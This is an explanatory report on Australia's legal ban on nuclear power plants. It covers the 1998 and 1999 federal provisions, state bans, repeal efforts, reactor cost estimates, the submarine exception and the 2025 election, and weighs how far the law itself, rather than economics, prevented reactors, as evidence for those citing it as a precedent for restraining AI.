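# Australia's legal ban on nuclear power and its use as a precedent for restraining AI

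## What does the ban forbid, and how did it become law?

Australia has more of the world's known uranium than any other country, between a quarter and a third by the usual estimates. It mines and exports the ore but has never had a nuclear power plant. Its one working reactor, at Lucas Heights in Sydney's southern suburbs, is for research and for making medical isotopes, the radioactive materials that hospitals use in scans and cancer treatment. A federal body, the Australian Nuclear Science and Technology Organisation (ANSTO), runs it. Federal law has forbidden nuclear power plants since December 1998, when Parliament wrote the prohibition into a radiation safety statute. Parliament repeated it in an environmental statute in 1999. People often call the ban a moratorium, although neither provision has an end date.

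People who want to ban or pause the development of artificial intelligence now also cite Australia's nuclear ban as evidence that a country can give up a powerful technology for decades. The strength of that evidence depends on how much of the outcome the law caused, since a parliament can forbid something that nobody was going to do anyway.

### The two provisions

The first provision is section 10 of the Australian Radiation Protection and Nuclear Safety Act 1998, or ARPANS Act. The Act created a federal regulator, ARPANSA, and required federal bodies to get a licence from its chief executive before building nuclear facilities or handling radioactive material. Section 10 covers four kinds of plant: nuclear power plants, fuel fabrication plants (which turn uranium into reactor fuel), enrichment plants (which raise the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction) and reprocessing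 facilities (which recover uranium and plutonium from spent fuel). As passed, the Federal Register of Legislation's *Australian Radiation Protection and Nuclear Safety Act 1998* (1998) states that nothing in the Act authorises anyone to build or run such a plant, and that the chief executive must not license one. The section carries no penalty of its own because it works by withholding permission.

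The second provision, section 140A of the Environment Protection and Biodiversity Conservation Act 1999 (EPBC Act), also bars an official, in this case the environment minister, from approving the same four kinds of plant. Gibson sets this out in *Current prohibitions on nuclear activities in Australia*, a guide for the federal Parliamentary Library. The EPBC Act is the main federal law on environmental approvals. Among other things, it requires anyone within its reach to get the minister's approval for a "nuclear action" that is likely to have a significant impact on the environment. Nuclear actions range from uranium mining to building a reactor.

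The two provisions apply to different builders. State law aside, section 10 of the ARPANS Act does not stop a private company from building a power reactor on its own land. That Act applies to federal bodies, companies in which the federal government has a controlling interest, contractors while they work for either, and people in certain federal places. A company building on its own account needs no ARPANSA licence, so it is unaffected by the rule that the chief executive cannot grant one. It does need environmental approval under the EPBC Act, which covers "constitutional corporations", the trading, financial and foreign companies over which the Constitution gives the federal Parliament power. Section 140A of that Act stops the minister from approving the project. If the company went ahead anyway, it would commit an offence and risk a civil penalty that, since August 2026, can run to a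 tenth of its annual turnover, according to Allens' *Federal environmental reform* (2026), a law firm's guide to recent changes in the EPBC Act.

If the federal government owned the reactor, both bans would apply. Section 10 rules out the licence it would need from ARPANSA, and section 140A rules out the environmental approval it would need under the EPBC Act, which also covers the federal government and its agencies. To allow a private plant, Parliament would have to repeal only section 140A. To allow government-owned plants, which the Coalition (the alliance of the Liberal and National parties) proposed in 2024, it would have to repeal both sections.

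Much nuclear activity remains legal. The chief executive may license research reactors, reactors that make industrial or medical materials, plants that prepare fuel for either, isotope factories and waste stores. Gibson also reads section 10 as not banning waste facilities. Companies mine uranium at Olympic Dam, Four Mile and Honeymoon in South Australia. Federal law treats them differently from other miners because uranium mining counts as a nuclear action and so needs the federal minister's approval, as the Minerals Council of Australia's *Mining and the EPBC Act nuclear action trigger* (2018) explains. Parliament has also changed the law to allow nuclear-powered submarines. Australian companies still may not turn uranium ore into fuel or run a power station on it.

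### State bans

Victoria and New South Wales, the two most populous states, legislated long before the federal Parliament did. Victoria's Nuclear Activities (Prohibitions) Act 1983 bans reactors, enrichment and uranium exploration. A New South Wales Act of 1986 bans uranium mining, enrichment, fuel fabrication, reprocessing and nuclear power plants, though the state has allowed exploration again since 2012. By 1998, even without a federal ban, no utility could lawfully have built a reactor in New South Wales to serve Sydney or in Victoria to serve Melbourne, so the absence of reactors can't be credited to the federal ban alone.

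Queensland passed its own prohibition in 2007. It requires the responsible state minister to hold a plebiscite of Queensland voters if the minister is satisfied that the federal government is moving to allow a prohibited plant in the state. Gibson finds no such clause in any other state or territory prohibition. The laws in South Australia, Western Australia and the Northern Territory deal mainly with nuclear waste, though South Australia also forbids conversion and enrichment.

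The federal Parliament could override all of these laws. Under section 109 of the Constitution, a federal law prevails over an inconsistent state law, which is invalid to the extent of the inconsistency. Gibson's example is the National Radioactive Waste Management Act 2012, which deprives state and territory laws of any effect that would hinder a national waste facility. Repealing the federal ban would not override the state bans, because it would not create a federal law that conflicts with them. Parliament would have to pass a law authorising reactors, and it would need a constitutional power to do so. A plebiscite in Queensland might embarrass a federal government that tried this, but it could not invalidate the law.

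The federal ban is ordinary legislation. Parliament can repeal it by passing a bill through both houses, without a referendum or a special majority. Legal difficulty therefore cannot explain why the ban is still there.

### From a licensing bill to a prohibition

The bill that became the ARPANS Act was designed to license nuclear facilities. State laws already regulated private users of radiation, but federal agencies had no equivalent regulator. ANSTO ran the Lucas Heights reactor under an authorisation from its own board, which a 1993 government review found inconsistent with international principles. John Howard's Coalition government introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on 8 April 1998. The bill allowed the chief executive to license "nuclear installations", which it defined to include power reactors and reprocessing plants. If Parliament had passed it as drafted, that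 one official could have licensed a federal nuclear power station.

That nearly happened. In early August, *Secretive nuclear bill* (Green, 1998), an article in the newspaper Green Left, reported that the House had passed the bill and that the Labor opposition had let it through. In the Senate, Dee Margetts of the Greens (WA), a small party, had objected to rushing it through at the end of the June sittings. After a general election in October, the government had to reintroduce the bill. In late November, at Margetts's instigation, the Senate sent it to a committee for a one-day hearing.

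A government senator, Sue Knowles, chaired the committee. In the Senate Community Affairs Legislation Committee's *Australian Radiation Protection and Nuclear Safety Bill 1998* (1998), the majority recommended that Parliament delete power reactors and reprocessing plants from the definition. Labor's members welcomed the deletion and added that such plants "should not be allowed to be established". In a minority report, Margetts and Natasha Stott Despoja, a member of the centrist Australian Democrats, objected that the chief executive could still license fuel fabrication and enrichment. They wanted Parliament either to prohibit these activities or to keep the decision for itself.

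When the Senate took up the bill on 9 December, the main parties already agreed that it should not provide for power reactors. In the official transcript, the Senate Hansard's *Australian Radiation Protection and Nuclear Safety Bill 1998* (1998), Michael Forshaw, speaking for Labor, said he understood that Australia had no intention of building a nuclear power facility, so the definition should not include one. Grant Tambling, for the government, confirmed that it meant to exclude power reactors, then withdrew his amendment in favour of Labor's wording.

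Margetts wanted an explicit ban. Leaving power plants out of the definition would have put them outside the licensing scheme without expressly prohibiting ARPANSA from licensing one. Her amendment listed the four kinds of installation that now appear in section 10, plus nuclear waste storage or disposal. She asked senators whether they would want any of these near their home town. She expected no resistance on power plants because, she said, there was "virtual unanimity in Australia in opposing nuclear power". No senator who spoke that day disagreed with her.

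The Senate finished the bill on 10 December, the last day of the sittings. Its bulletin, *For the sitting period 10 November-10 December* (1998), records that senators agreed to one amendment from the Greens (WA) and another from Labor. Labor's amendment was the new definition, and the Greens' was almost certainly the prohibition. The prohibition went to the House that night with waste facilities missing from its list of banned facilities.

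The House took about five minutes to accept all nineteen Senate amendments. The health minister, Michael Wooldridge, moved that members accept them at 11.38 pm, Jenny Macklin replied for Labor, and Wooldridge answered her at 11.43. The House then agreed without a formal vote count, as the House of Representatives Hansard's *Australian Radiation Protection and Nuclear Safety Bill 1998* (1998) shows. Macklin devoted two sentences to the ban and most of her speech to two measures the government had refused in the Senate, a restriction on commercial waste sites and a compulsory public inquiry before any major new nuclear facility. The Act received royal assent on 24 December.

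The government's concessions and refusals are evidence of whether the ban was binding, meaning whether it stopped anything that somebody would otherwise have done. The government conceded on power plants, which nobody in the debate was proposing to build. It refused to concede on two matters where it had plans. The first was waste. The industry minister, Nick Minchin, had told the Senate on 8 December that the government would name a preferred site for a national repository by the middle of 1999. The second was a replacement for the Lucas Heights reactor, which a compulsory inquiry could have delayed.

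Enrichment is a less clear case. Bob Brown, a Greens senator from Tasmania, drew attention to Silex, a research project at Lucas Heights on enriching uranium with lasers. Tambling passed on ANSTO's denial that any enrichment research there was for weapons, and Brown said he would return with the government's own report on the project. Section 10 bars a licence for an enrichment plant, not research into the process. Still, somebody in Australia was working on enrichment, while nobody in the debate mentioned comparable work on power reactors.

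### Did Howard trade the ban for a new reactor?

A popular story gives a different account of the ban's origin, in which Howard agreed to prohibit nuclear power because he needed the Senate's help to get a new research reactor at Lucas Heights. Some of the circumstances fit. The government had no majority in the Senate, it wanted to replace a forty-year-old reactor, and the new agency was to license the replacement. Margetts had already shown that a single senator could slow the bill down.

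Little in the parliamentary record supports the story. The government had decided to replace the reactor before the debate began, as Forshaw complained, and Wooldridge told the House that the industry minister was responsible for deciding whether to have such a facility. Labor had promised to support the bill, so the government had a majority without the Greens or the Democrats. Government senators had recommended dropping power reactors a week before Margetts moved her ban. The Greens also offered nothing in exchange. Margetts restated her party's total opposition to the nuclear fuel cycle, and she, Labor and the Democrats all pressed for the public inquiry that the government wanted to avoid.

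*Limits placed on nuclear activities?* (1998), an Australian Conservation Foundation update for supporters dated 11 December, called the prohibition the major change to the bill. The foundation, an environmental group, had helped develop a number of the amendments, and it credited "hard and fast work" and cooperation among all the parties, including the government. It described the loss of the public inquiry as a disappointment, blamed the government and two independent senators, and did not mention a trade.

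This evidence cannot rule out a private understanding, which need not have left any trace in Hansard or a campaign newsletter. But the evidence fits a more modest explanation better. The government wanted a regulator in place before work began on the new reactor, the parliamentary year was ending, and the government gave up almost nothing by banning plants it had no plan to build.

### The second provision, 1999

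The foundation saw at once that the new Act would not cover private companies or state governments. Environmental groups were thinking of one company in particular, Seattle-based Pangea Resources, which hoped to build a dump in the Australian outback for high-level nuclear waste from around the world. A leaked promotional video had made the plan public that month. The foundation proposed closing the gap in the coming EPBC bill.

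Parliament passed the EPBC Act in 1999, after the government negotiated its terms with the Democrats. Section 140A uses the same list of four plants as section 10 but applies it to private builders, so it is the first provision a commercial electricity company would face. This list also omits waste facilities. A scheme like Pangea's therefore needed the minister's approval under the new Act but was not banned outright, even though it was the only one of these projects that a company was actively promoting. Western Australia and South Australia passed their own Acts on nuclear waste in 1999 and 2000.

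### The 2025 reform and the law today

In 2025 Parliament rewrote large parts of the EPBC Act. An independent review by Graeme Samuel, completed in 2020, had recommended keeping federal control over nuclear actions and aligning it with ARPANSA's rules. The Parliamentary Library's digest for members of parliament, *Environment Protection Reform Bill 2025* (2025), describes renaming "nuclear actions" as "radiological exposure actions" and clarifying which mining the category covers. Under the new definition, in the Federal Register of Legislation's *Environment Protection Reform Act 2025* (2025), uranium mining stays in the category unless it involves only trace amounts, and the uranium-mining item does not cover the recovery of mineral sands or rare earths. Establishing a nuclear installation is the first item on the list. The amendments to this part of the EPBC Act replace section 139 but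 leave section 140A unchanged.

The reform took effect in stages. The official compilation of the EPBC Act dated 1 July 2026 (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026) still used the old term. The remaining provisions were due to start automatically on 1 December 2026, and Beef Central's *Warning as EPBC laws come into effect today* (2026) reported that day that they had. The ban therefore remains intact as of December 2026. ARPANSA cannot license a nuclear power plant for a federal body, and the environment minister cannot approve one for anyone.

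The EPBC Act contains a possible way around section 140A. The minister may exempt an action from needing approval if the minister considers this to be in the national interest. This power predates the 2025 Act, which restated it in more detail, and the section that grants it makes no exception for reactors. On the face of the text, section 140A would not block an exempt project, because the project would not need the approval that the minister is barred from giving. (The 2025 reform also introduced "national interest proposals", which can escape some of the new environmental tests but still need approval, so section 140A still applies to them.) No minister has used the exemption for a power reactor. An exemption may last only as long as is reasonably necessary to address the national interest in question, which would be hard to reconcile with a plant meant to run for sixty years. It also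 would not help a federally owned plant, because section 10 is in a different Act.

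## Why has the ban lasted, and would nuclear plants have been built without it?

*Nuclear energy reviews and inquiries* (Welch, 2024), written for the federal Parliamentary Library, summarises the seven major inquiries into nuclear energy that federal and state bodies held between 2005 and 2023. Four recommended lifting the federal ban in whole or in part, but no federal government has introduced a bill to do so.

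One explanation is that the law itself kept nuclear plants from being built. Repeal would lose a government votes and has to pass the Senate, and no company will pay to plan a power station that it is not allowed to build. The other is that the ban never stopped a plant that would otherwise have been built. Coal was cheap and nuclear power was expensive, so nobody wanted repeal badly enough to make a government act. Both could be partly true, but if the law was the main obstacle, there should be evidence of somebody ordering reactors before it existed.

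### Howard's opening, 2005–2007

The Coalition had its best chance to repeal the ban between July 2005 and November 2007, when it lost the election. It held 39 of the 76 Senate seats from July 2005 to June 2008, so while in government it could have passed a repeal without votes from any other party. However, a single defector could have blocked the repeal by producing a tie, because a tied vote in the Senate fails.

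In June 2006 Howard appointed a taskforce on uranium and nuclear energy under Ziggy Switkowski, a nuclear physicist who had run the telephone company Telstra. Its December report found that nuclear electricity would cost 20 to 50 per cent more than electricity from a new coal plant, according to a summary by the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee. The gap was likely to close only if emitters had to pay for their greenhouse gases, and even then the first private reactors might need government support. The first plant would take at least ten years to deliver power, and more likely fifteen. The taskforce also described a scenario in which up to 25 reactors supplied about a third of Australia's electricity, but it made no recommendations.

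In November 2006 a House of Representatives committee went further, recommending that governments set up a licensing system for a nuclear fuel industry and then repeal or amend both section 10 and section 140A. The committee was mainly interested in processing uranium before export. The government replied in March 2007 that it "noted" the recommendation and would draw up a work plan on regulation, as Welch records. In April Howard announced that the government would repeal both provisions, but it lost office without introducing a bill.

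The approaching election might explain that failure, though the Senate cannot. Labor kept asking where the reactors would go, and the Australia Institute, a think tank opposed to nuclear power, published a list of 19 likely sites. Queensland passed its own ban. In 2007 Howard promised local communities a binding vote on any plant. *Nuclear power for Australia* (2023), a history by the Australian Energy Council, the electricity industry's association, attributes this promise to a wish to neutralise the issue. This all fits the view that repeal loses votes. But the government also had little to lose by waiting. Howard expected private companies to build any reactors and did not expect to see one within two or three years. His taskforce had just told him that these companies would need a price on emissions, which Australia did not yet have, and perhaps a subsidy.

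### Inquiries without a bill, 2013–2023

The Coalition returned to office in September 2013 and governed until May 2022, this time without a Senate majority. To repeal the ban, it would have needed votes from Labor, the Greens or enough independents and small parties. It never put repeal to a Senate vote, so it is unknown whether it could have won that support.

In 2016 a royal commission set up by South Australia's Labor government recommended that the state seek repeal of the federal ban. The commission had found that a nuclear plant would not be commercially viable in the state under existing market rules, but it wanted to keep the option open in case Australia needed nuclear power to cut emissions. The state government declined, saying it could not justify pursuing repeal because nuclear power was not cost-effective in the short to medium term.

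The second call to relax the ban came from the Coalition's own members of parliament. In 2019 the energy minister, Angus Taylor, asked a House committee to examine the prerequisites for nuclear energy, under terms of reference stating that the moratorium "will remain in place". The committee, chaired by Ted O'Brien, still recommended lifting it for the newest designs, subject to a technology assessment and the consent of local communities. These designs included small modular reactors, which are smaller than conventional plants and meant to be built largely in factories. Labor's members and the independent Zali Steggall dissented. The government had not responded when it lost office, and Welch found no response as of June 2024.

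By the time Switkowski gave evidence to that inquiry, he had become more pessimistic. He said it was too late to build large reactors in Australia. He argued that a large plant would cost at least US$10 billion and take about fifteen years, and that nobody could complete one without strong community support and agreement between the major federal parties.

Two state inquiries ran at about the same time. In New South Wales, an upper house committee recommended repealing both the state and federal bans. The state's Coalition government only noted the proposal to repeal its own Act. In Victoria, a committee found that discussion of nuclear power was "entirely theoretical" while the federal ban stood, and that for the time being the industry would be unviable without subsidy.

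After the Coalition lost power, some of its senators put forward a bill to repeal the federal ban. Matt Canavan, a Nationals senator, introduced it in September 2022 with eight co-sponsors. A Senate committee received 152 submissions on the bill and recommended in August 2023 that the Senate reject it. The Senate never voted on it, and the Parliament of Australia's record of the *Environment and Other Legislation Amendment (Removing Nuclear Energy Prohibitions) Bill 2022* (2022) shows that it lapsed in July 2025.

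The Coalition had one clear chance to repeal the ban, in 2005–2007, and a doubtful one in 2013–2022, but took neither. Its members in the House and Senate pressed for repeal more firmly than its ministers did.

### Jervis Bay, a reactor project before the ban

Australia came closest to building a nuclear power station when no law banned it. In 1969 the Coalition prime minister, John Gorton, promised a 500-megawatt plant at Jervis Bay, on the coast south of Sydney. According to the Australian Energy Council, the government called for tenders in February 1970 and received fourteen, from seven organisations in Britain, the United States, West Germany and Canada. The government budgeted $2.4 million and set an opening date of 31 December 1975. A local newspaper predicted that the plant would be the first of 20 by 1990.

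Gorton then lost the prime ministership to William McMahon, who deferred the project for a year. In 1971 the Treasury prepared the first full cost analysis and found nuclear power far more expensive than coal. The government shelved the plant.

The Jervis Bay project is the closest thing in this history to a natural test of whether plants would have been built without a ban. It had a site, a federal government willing to pay and suppliers competing for the work, and it failed even though no law prohibited it. The lack of reactor orders from utilities in Victoria, New South Wales, Queensland and Western Australia in the years that followed suggests the same conclusion. Victoria did not ban reactors until 1983, and New South Wales did not until 1986. Queensland and Western Australia, which the minister responsible for Jervis Bay had named as likely future customers, had no ban on power reactors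 before the federal one of 1998.

The test has limits. Historians still argue over whether Gorton's government wanted the plant only for electricity, and the change of prime minister may have mattered as much as the Treasury's figures. The plant was also compared with coal at a time when nobody had to count carbon emissions. In 1970 only the New South Wales grid was large enough to absorb a 500-megawatt unit, then the smallest size thought economic. Australia's grids have since grown and its coal plants have aged, so the case for reactors now has to rest on current costs.

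### What a reactor would cost now

The usual source for those costs is GenCost, a yearly comparison by CSIRO (the national science agency) and the electricity market operator. The latest edition, *GenCost 2025-26* (Graham, Hayward and Foster 2026), puts the construction cost of a large reactor at A$10,332 per kilowatt and of a small modular reactor at A$28,009. New black coal costs A$6,946 per kilowatt, onshore wind A$3,248 and large-scale solar A$1,621. Construction cost alone does not show which is cheapest, because plants differ in how much they run and how long they last.

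GenCost therefore also estimates a levelised cost, the price per megawatt-hour that a plant must earn to cover its costs and give investors a return. The calculation adds interest during construction to the building cost, turns the total into equal yearly repayments, adds the yearly running cost and divides by yearly output. Fuel and other costs that vary with output come last:

Levelised cost = [K × (1 + r)^b × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n) + F] / H + V

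For a large reactor K is the building cost of $10,332 per kilowatt, r is a real return of 7 per cent, b is a construction time of 5.8 years and n is a repayment period of 30 years. F is a fixed running cost of $200 per kilowatt a year. H is the yearly output of each kilowatt, about 7.8 megawatt-hours if the plant runs at 89 per cent of capacity, and V is about $17 for fuel and other variable costs. The result is roughly $200 per megawatt-hour, the bottom of GenCost's current range for large reactors. Changing one assumption at a time in the same formula shows which of them matter most:

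| Assumption changed | Cost per megawatt-hour (2025 Australian dollars) |
|---|---|
| None | $200 |
| 60 years to repay instead of 30 | $183 |
| 8.2 years to build instead of 5.8 | $229 |
| Plant runs at 53% of capacity, with slightly dearer fuel | $328 |
| 4% return instead of 7% | $139 |
| First plant in the country, costing 120% more to build | $391 |

By the same method, new black coal costs $120 to $203, compared with $200 to $328 for large reactors and $433 to $718 for small ones. Nuclear power costs over 60 per cent more than new coal at both ends of the range. That gap is wider than the one Switkowski's taskforce found in 2006, although the two studies used different methods.

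Nuclear power's main rivals are now wind and solar rather than coal. Graham and colleagues modelled the whole eastern and southern grid in 2050, including the storage and transmission that wind and solar need. A system consistent with Australia's net zero target, with wind and solar supplying 93 per cent of electricity, would cost $141 to $152 per megawatt-hour, compared with $183 to $323 for large reactors. In one set of runs, the model had to include two nuclear projects at the higher prices expected of newcomers, and could then add any number at the standard price. It added no more at any of the five emissions targets tested.

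Nuclear companies and their supporters have disputed GenCost for years. Coalition senators collected many of their objections in a dissent from the 2023 Senate report. Tony Irwin of SMR Nuclear Technology, a consulting company, complained that the figure for small reactors, $16,000 per kilowatt, dated from 2018 and had an uncertain origin. Others asked why GenCost left out large reactors, the kind that other countries were building. These were fair criticisms, and later editions have addressed both. The small-reactor estimate now comes from a real project at Darlington in Canada, four 300-megawatt units for C$20.9 billion, and is much higher than the figure Irwin objected to. The large-reactor estimate starts from costs in South Korea. That choice isn't biased against nuclear power, because South Korea is probably the one developed country where new reactors have recently made business sense.

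Irwin also pointed out that a reactor lasts 60 years and a solar farm about 25. Graham and colleagues reply that lenders want their money back well before a plant wears out. The difference in lifespan matters less than it seems because, at a 7 per cent return, income after year 30 adds little to what an investor will pay today, as the table shows. If anything, the assumed construction time favours the nuclear industry, since an earlier GenCost found that the world median had risen to 8.2 years, as reported in Capital Brief's *No cost advantage from nuclear, CSIRO report finds*.

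It is harder to estimate how much an Australian reactor would run. Many reactors overseas run more than 90 per cent of the time, but GenCost's lower figure of 53 per cent comes from Australian coal plants, which have to cut output when demand is low. A new reactor would face the same problem, and abundant solar power at midday could make it worse.

The strongest objection is that a government that accepted a 4 per cent return could cut the cost of electricity from a large reactor to about $139 a megawatt-hour, although electricity from a first plant would still cost around $255. Cheap public finance would also lower the cost of wind and solar, because nearly all their costs also come at the start. Still, on these figures, the ban seems to matter more to a government willing to lend cheaply and absorb cost overruns than to private companies.

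### Does the ban hide the demand?

Supporters of repeal answer that nobody can measure demand for something illegal. The head of Ultra Safe Nuclear's Australian company told the 2023 inquiry that the claim that nuclear power costs too much could not be tested, because "no commercial transaction can even be discussed". Victoria's committee had accepted part of this argument in 2020. It found that nobody could cost nuclear power accurately under a prohibition, and that nobody would prepare a business case for a plant with no likelihood of going ahead.

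Expertise suffers too. The Australian Academy of Science told the inquiry that, outside the national nuclear organisation, Australia might have as few as three permanent researchers in experimental nuclear physics. Inexperience also raises costs. GenCost adds a 120 per cent premium to the price of a first large reactor because a country has to assemble the workers, suppliers and skills from nothing. The premium halves for the second project and disappears by the third. A ban that stops the first project therefore helps to preserve one of the reasons nuclear power is thought too expensive.

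The argument is sound but incomplete. It can't explain why utilities kept building coal plants before the ban, when companies were free to propose nuclear ones, or what happened abroad. In a 2020 research paper quoted by the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee, Ian Cronshaw noted that it had been hard to make a business case for new reactors in almost all developed countries over the previous two decades. Many of those countries had no ban and had trained workers and experienced regulators.

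Coalition senators argue that repeal has no downside. If nuclear power is too expensive, legalising it changes nothing, and if it is cheap, the ban keeps bills high. The Australia Institute, which supports the ban, accepts that it isn't blocking any serious project, because none exists. But it disputes that markets would decide whether plants are built, since governments have put public money into a gas plant and a huge hydroelectric scheme that it considers bad investments. It says the ban is useful because it stops speculators from seeking subsidies and taking up the time of officials and local communities.

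That is close to an agreed account of what the law does. It has probably not prevented any reactor that a company would have built with its own money. It has prevented feasibility studies, site proposals and requests for subsidy, and with enough public support one of those might eventually have led to a power station. Even if parliament had repealed the ban in 2007, a plant would have been unlikely to produce electricity before the early 2020s, on the taskforce's more probable timetable. This helps explain why the ban has lasted. Ministers could see that repeal would hurt them politically, and no company was offering to build a plant if they went ahead.

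### The exception for submarines

Parliament has loosened the ban once, for a project the government wanted. In September 2021 Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS, a security pact under which Australia would acquire at least eight nuclear-powered submarines. Labor, then in opposition, broadly supported the plan the same day. A submarine's reactor is a nuclear power plant in the ordinary sense, so the two federal provisions might have stopped regulators from approving work on it.

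The *Defence Legislation Amendment (Naval Nuclear Propulsion) Act 2023* removed that doubt. It added a subsection to section 10 of the ARPANS Act and another to section 140A of the EPBC Act. Both exempt reactors for propelling conventionally armed submarines from the item "nuclear power plant" on the list of banned installations. The 2023 Act also added this exception to section 10's ban on ARPANSA's chief executive issuing licences, and made matching changes to three related sections of the EPBC Act.

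The exception is narrow, because the ban still covers reactors on land, and it covers fuel fabrication, enrichment and reprocessing even for the submarines. The defence minister has said that the submarines' reactors will arrive as sealed units, according to a briefing for members of parliament, *Defence Legislation Amendment (Naval Nuclear Propulsion) Bill 2023* (Gibson and Broinowski, 2023).

The government introduced this bill on 10 May 2023, and it became law less than eight weeks later, on 3 July. Canavan's bill to repeal the same two provisions was before the Senate throughout that time. Cost did not stop the submarines, although the Greens, citing the Parliamentary Budget Office, put it at more than $368 billion. The navy did not have to compete with coal or solar power. Both major parties supported the change, so neither could win votes from the other by opposing it.

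Coalition senators called it illogical to allow reactors in Australian ports but not on land. They added that every other country with nuclear submarines also has a nuclear power industry, which trains people and offers submariners jobs after they leave the navy. The Labor government kept the ban on civil nuclear power.

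## What happened when the Coalition campaigned to lift the ban?

On 19 June 2024 Peter Dutton, the Liberal leader of the opposition, proposed that the federal government build and own nuclear power stations. Earlier proposals to repeal the ban did not include building any. Dutton's was the first plan since Jervis Bay in which a party that could win government offered to pay for reactors, and the first that the federal ban would clearly have blocked.

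### The 2024 plan

The Liberal Party's *Australia's Energy Future* (2024) named seven sites for nuclear plants, each at a coal plant that had closed or was due to close: Liddell and Mount Piper in New South Wales, Loy Yang in Victoria, Tarong and Callide in Queensland, Northern in South Australia and Muja in Western Australia. Northern and Muja would get only small modular reactors. The party chose coal sites because they had cooling water, transmission lines and skilled workers nearby. The government would own the plants, and experienced nuclear companies would build and run them as its partners.

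The first two projects would produce power by 2035 if the government chose small modular reactors, or by 2037 if it chose large ones such as the American AP1000 or the South Korean APR1400. All seven plants would be running by 2050, according to The Nightly's *Peter Dutton finally unveils bold nuclear plan*. The first dates allowed ten or twelve years from an election in 2025, while Switkowski's taskforce had thought fifteen years more likely than ten.

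The announcement gave no cost, number of reactors per site or total capacity, and Labor's energy minister, Chris Bowen, attacked it for leaving them out. The only capacity it gave was 1.1 gigawatts for a single AP1000 reactor, about twice that of the plant planned for Jervis Bay.

Because the government would have owned the reactors, Parliament would have had to repeal both federal provisions. Chiam, Aitken and colleagues, in *Australia's energy transition*, a guide from the law firm Allens, list what else the plan required. Parliament would have had to amend three related sections of the EPBC Act that block other routes to approval. The plan also needed a regulator able to license power stations, which Parliament could have provided by enlarging ARPANSA's role or by passing a separate Act, as it did in 2024 for the safety of the nuclear submarines. Finally, the plan needed rules on liability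 for accidents. Most countries with nuclear power make the operator liable regardless of fault, cap the amount and often have the government cover the rest. Australia has signed but not ratified a treaty on such compensation.

The states were a harder problem. Chiam and colleagues expected that five states and the Northern Territory would have to lift their own bans, and in June 2024 Labor governed every state with a proposed site. Dutton could not count on conservative state leaders either. The Gloucester Advocate reported that those in New South Wales, Victoria, Queensland and Western Australia had no plans for nuclear power, though South Australia's was open to it. Dutton said a Coalition government could acquire the land compulsorily. With the Senate's agreement, it could also have overridden the state bans.

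### The costings

The plan had not been costed until December 2024, when the consulting firm Frontier Economics published *Economic analysis of including nuclear power in the NEM* (2024). The firm says it paid for and directed the work itself, after consulting the Coalition about its plans. The report covers the National Electricity Market, the grid that serves the eastern and southern states, and uses two forecasts by the market operator. Demand for electricity grows quickly in "Step Change", as people and industries give up gas and oil, and more slowly in "Progressive". The operator considered the two almost equally likely. Frontier costed each one with and without about 13,000 megawatts of nuclear power, added from 2036 onwards.

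| Demand forecast | Total cost to 2051 without nuclear | With nuclear | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step Change | $594 billion | $446 billion | $148 billion |
| Progressive | $437 billion | $331 billion | $106 billion |

The headline claim was that the Coalition's approach would be 44 per cent cheaper than Labor's, saving $263 billion. That saving is the difference between the Progressive forecast with nuclear power ($331 billion) and the Step Change forecast without it ($594 billion). Switching from Step Change to Progressive saves $157 billion even without nuclear power, so more than half of the saving can come from assuming a smaller electricity system.

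Critics noticed this at once. The Clean Energy Council's *Analysis of Frontier's second report on costs of nuclear power* (2024), from the renewable energy industry's association, objected that the two sides of the comparison assumed different demand. An academic quoted by Scimex, a science news service, called it "comparing apples with oranges" because the slower forecast also implies more global warming. Hopkins reported in the Latrobe Valley Express that Danny Price of Frontier replied that nuclear power lowered costs in both forecasts, by 25 per cent like for like. Price was right about what the model found, but the like-for-like saving is the relevant one for judging reactors, and the Coalition's headline figure was much bigger.

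Even the 25 per cent figure depends on other assumptions. Frontier priced every reactor, including the first, at $10,000 per kilowatt. That is close to GenCost's figure for a large plant, but it leaves out the premium GenCost adds for a country new to the technology. Frontier calculated that the price would have to double permanently before the advantage disappeared, so a temporary premium alone would probably not reverse the result. Timing is a bigger weakness. The Clean Energy Council called a 2036 start impossible, and in the model about 65 per cent of the coal fleet runs past the closure dates assumed by the market operator. Frontier pointed out that those dates were earlier than the ones the owners had announced. Still, if the reactors were late, somebody would have to keep old coal plants running even longer or pay for something else.

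The modelling put reactors only in New South Wales, Queensland and Victoria, so its costing left out the two sites reserved for small modular reactors, the more expensive kind. At Frontier's price, 13,000 megawatts would cost about $130 billion to build, not counting the 1 per cent yearly fall in costs it assumed.

### What the 2025 election showed

In 2024 Dutton said he would welcome an election that voters treated as a referendum on nuclear power and energy policy. By the time of the campaign he was talking about other things. In his formal reply to the government's budget, he mentioned gas 23 times and nuclear power twice, according to the *Post election brief* (2025) by the Climate Council, a group that campaigns for renewable energy.

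Labor won the May 2025 election with 94 of the 150 seats in the House of Representatives, 17 more than in 2022. Its lead in votes was much smaller. Sondagio's *Australian federal election polls* records 34.6 per cent of first preferences for Labor and 31.8 per cent for the Coalition. The Liberal Party's vote was its lowest since the party was founded in 1944.

There is some evidence that the nuclear policy hurt the Coalition's vote. Renew Economy, a news site that favours renewables, cites polling published by News Corp newspapers in April 2025 that found the policy "driving a collapse" in the Coalition's vote in marginal seats. In a Griffith University survey of more than 4,000 people, support for keeping the ban rose from 51 per cent in 2023 to 59 per cent in 2024, and opposition fell from 34 to 30 per cent, according to Monash University's *What Australians really think of nuclear power*.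 Coalition members of parliament did not think the policy had cost them the election. Dan Tehan, who became their energy spokesman afterwards, blamed a "dishonest campaign" by Labor about the policy's cost, according to *Libs nuclear bond solidifies as leader stamps authority* (2025), a report by the news agency AAP published by Michael West Media.

The main academic survey of voters, reported in *The 2025 Australian Federal Election* (Cameron, McAllister and colleagues, 2025), gives a less dramatic picture, with 38 per cent in favour of nuclear power, 37 per cent against and the rest neutral. Among people who had voted for the Coalition, 62 per cent were in favour and only 12 per cent against. The Coalition figures cover only the voters it kept, so they don't measure how many others it lost over the reactors.

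Cameron and colleagues also asked voters which of ten issues mattered most to them. Cost of living came first, chosen by 36 per cent, and nuclear power was not on the list. Labor led on nine of the ten issues, including economic management, where it had never led before in this series of surveys, and voters preferred Anthony Albanese to Dutton as leader. The Coalition would probably have lost without its nuclear policy. But the policy may have made the defeat worse by hurting the Coalition on cost of living, since Labor kept asking what the Coalition would cut to pay for the plants.

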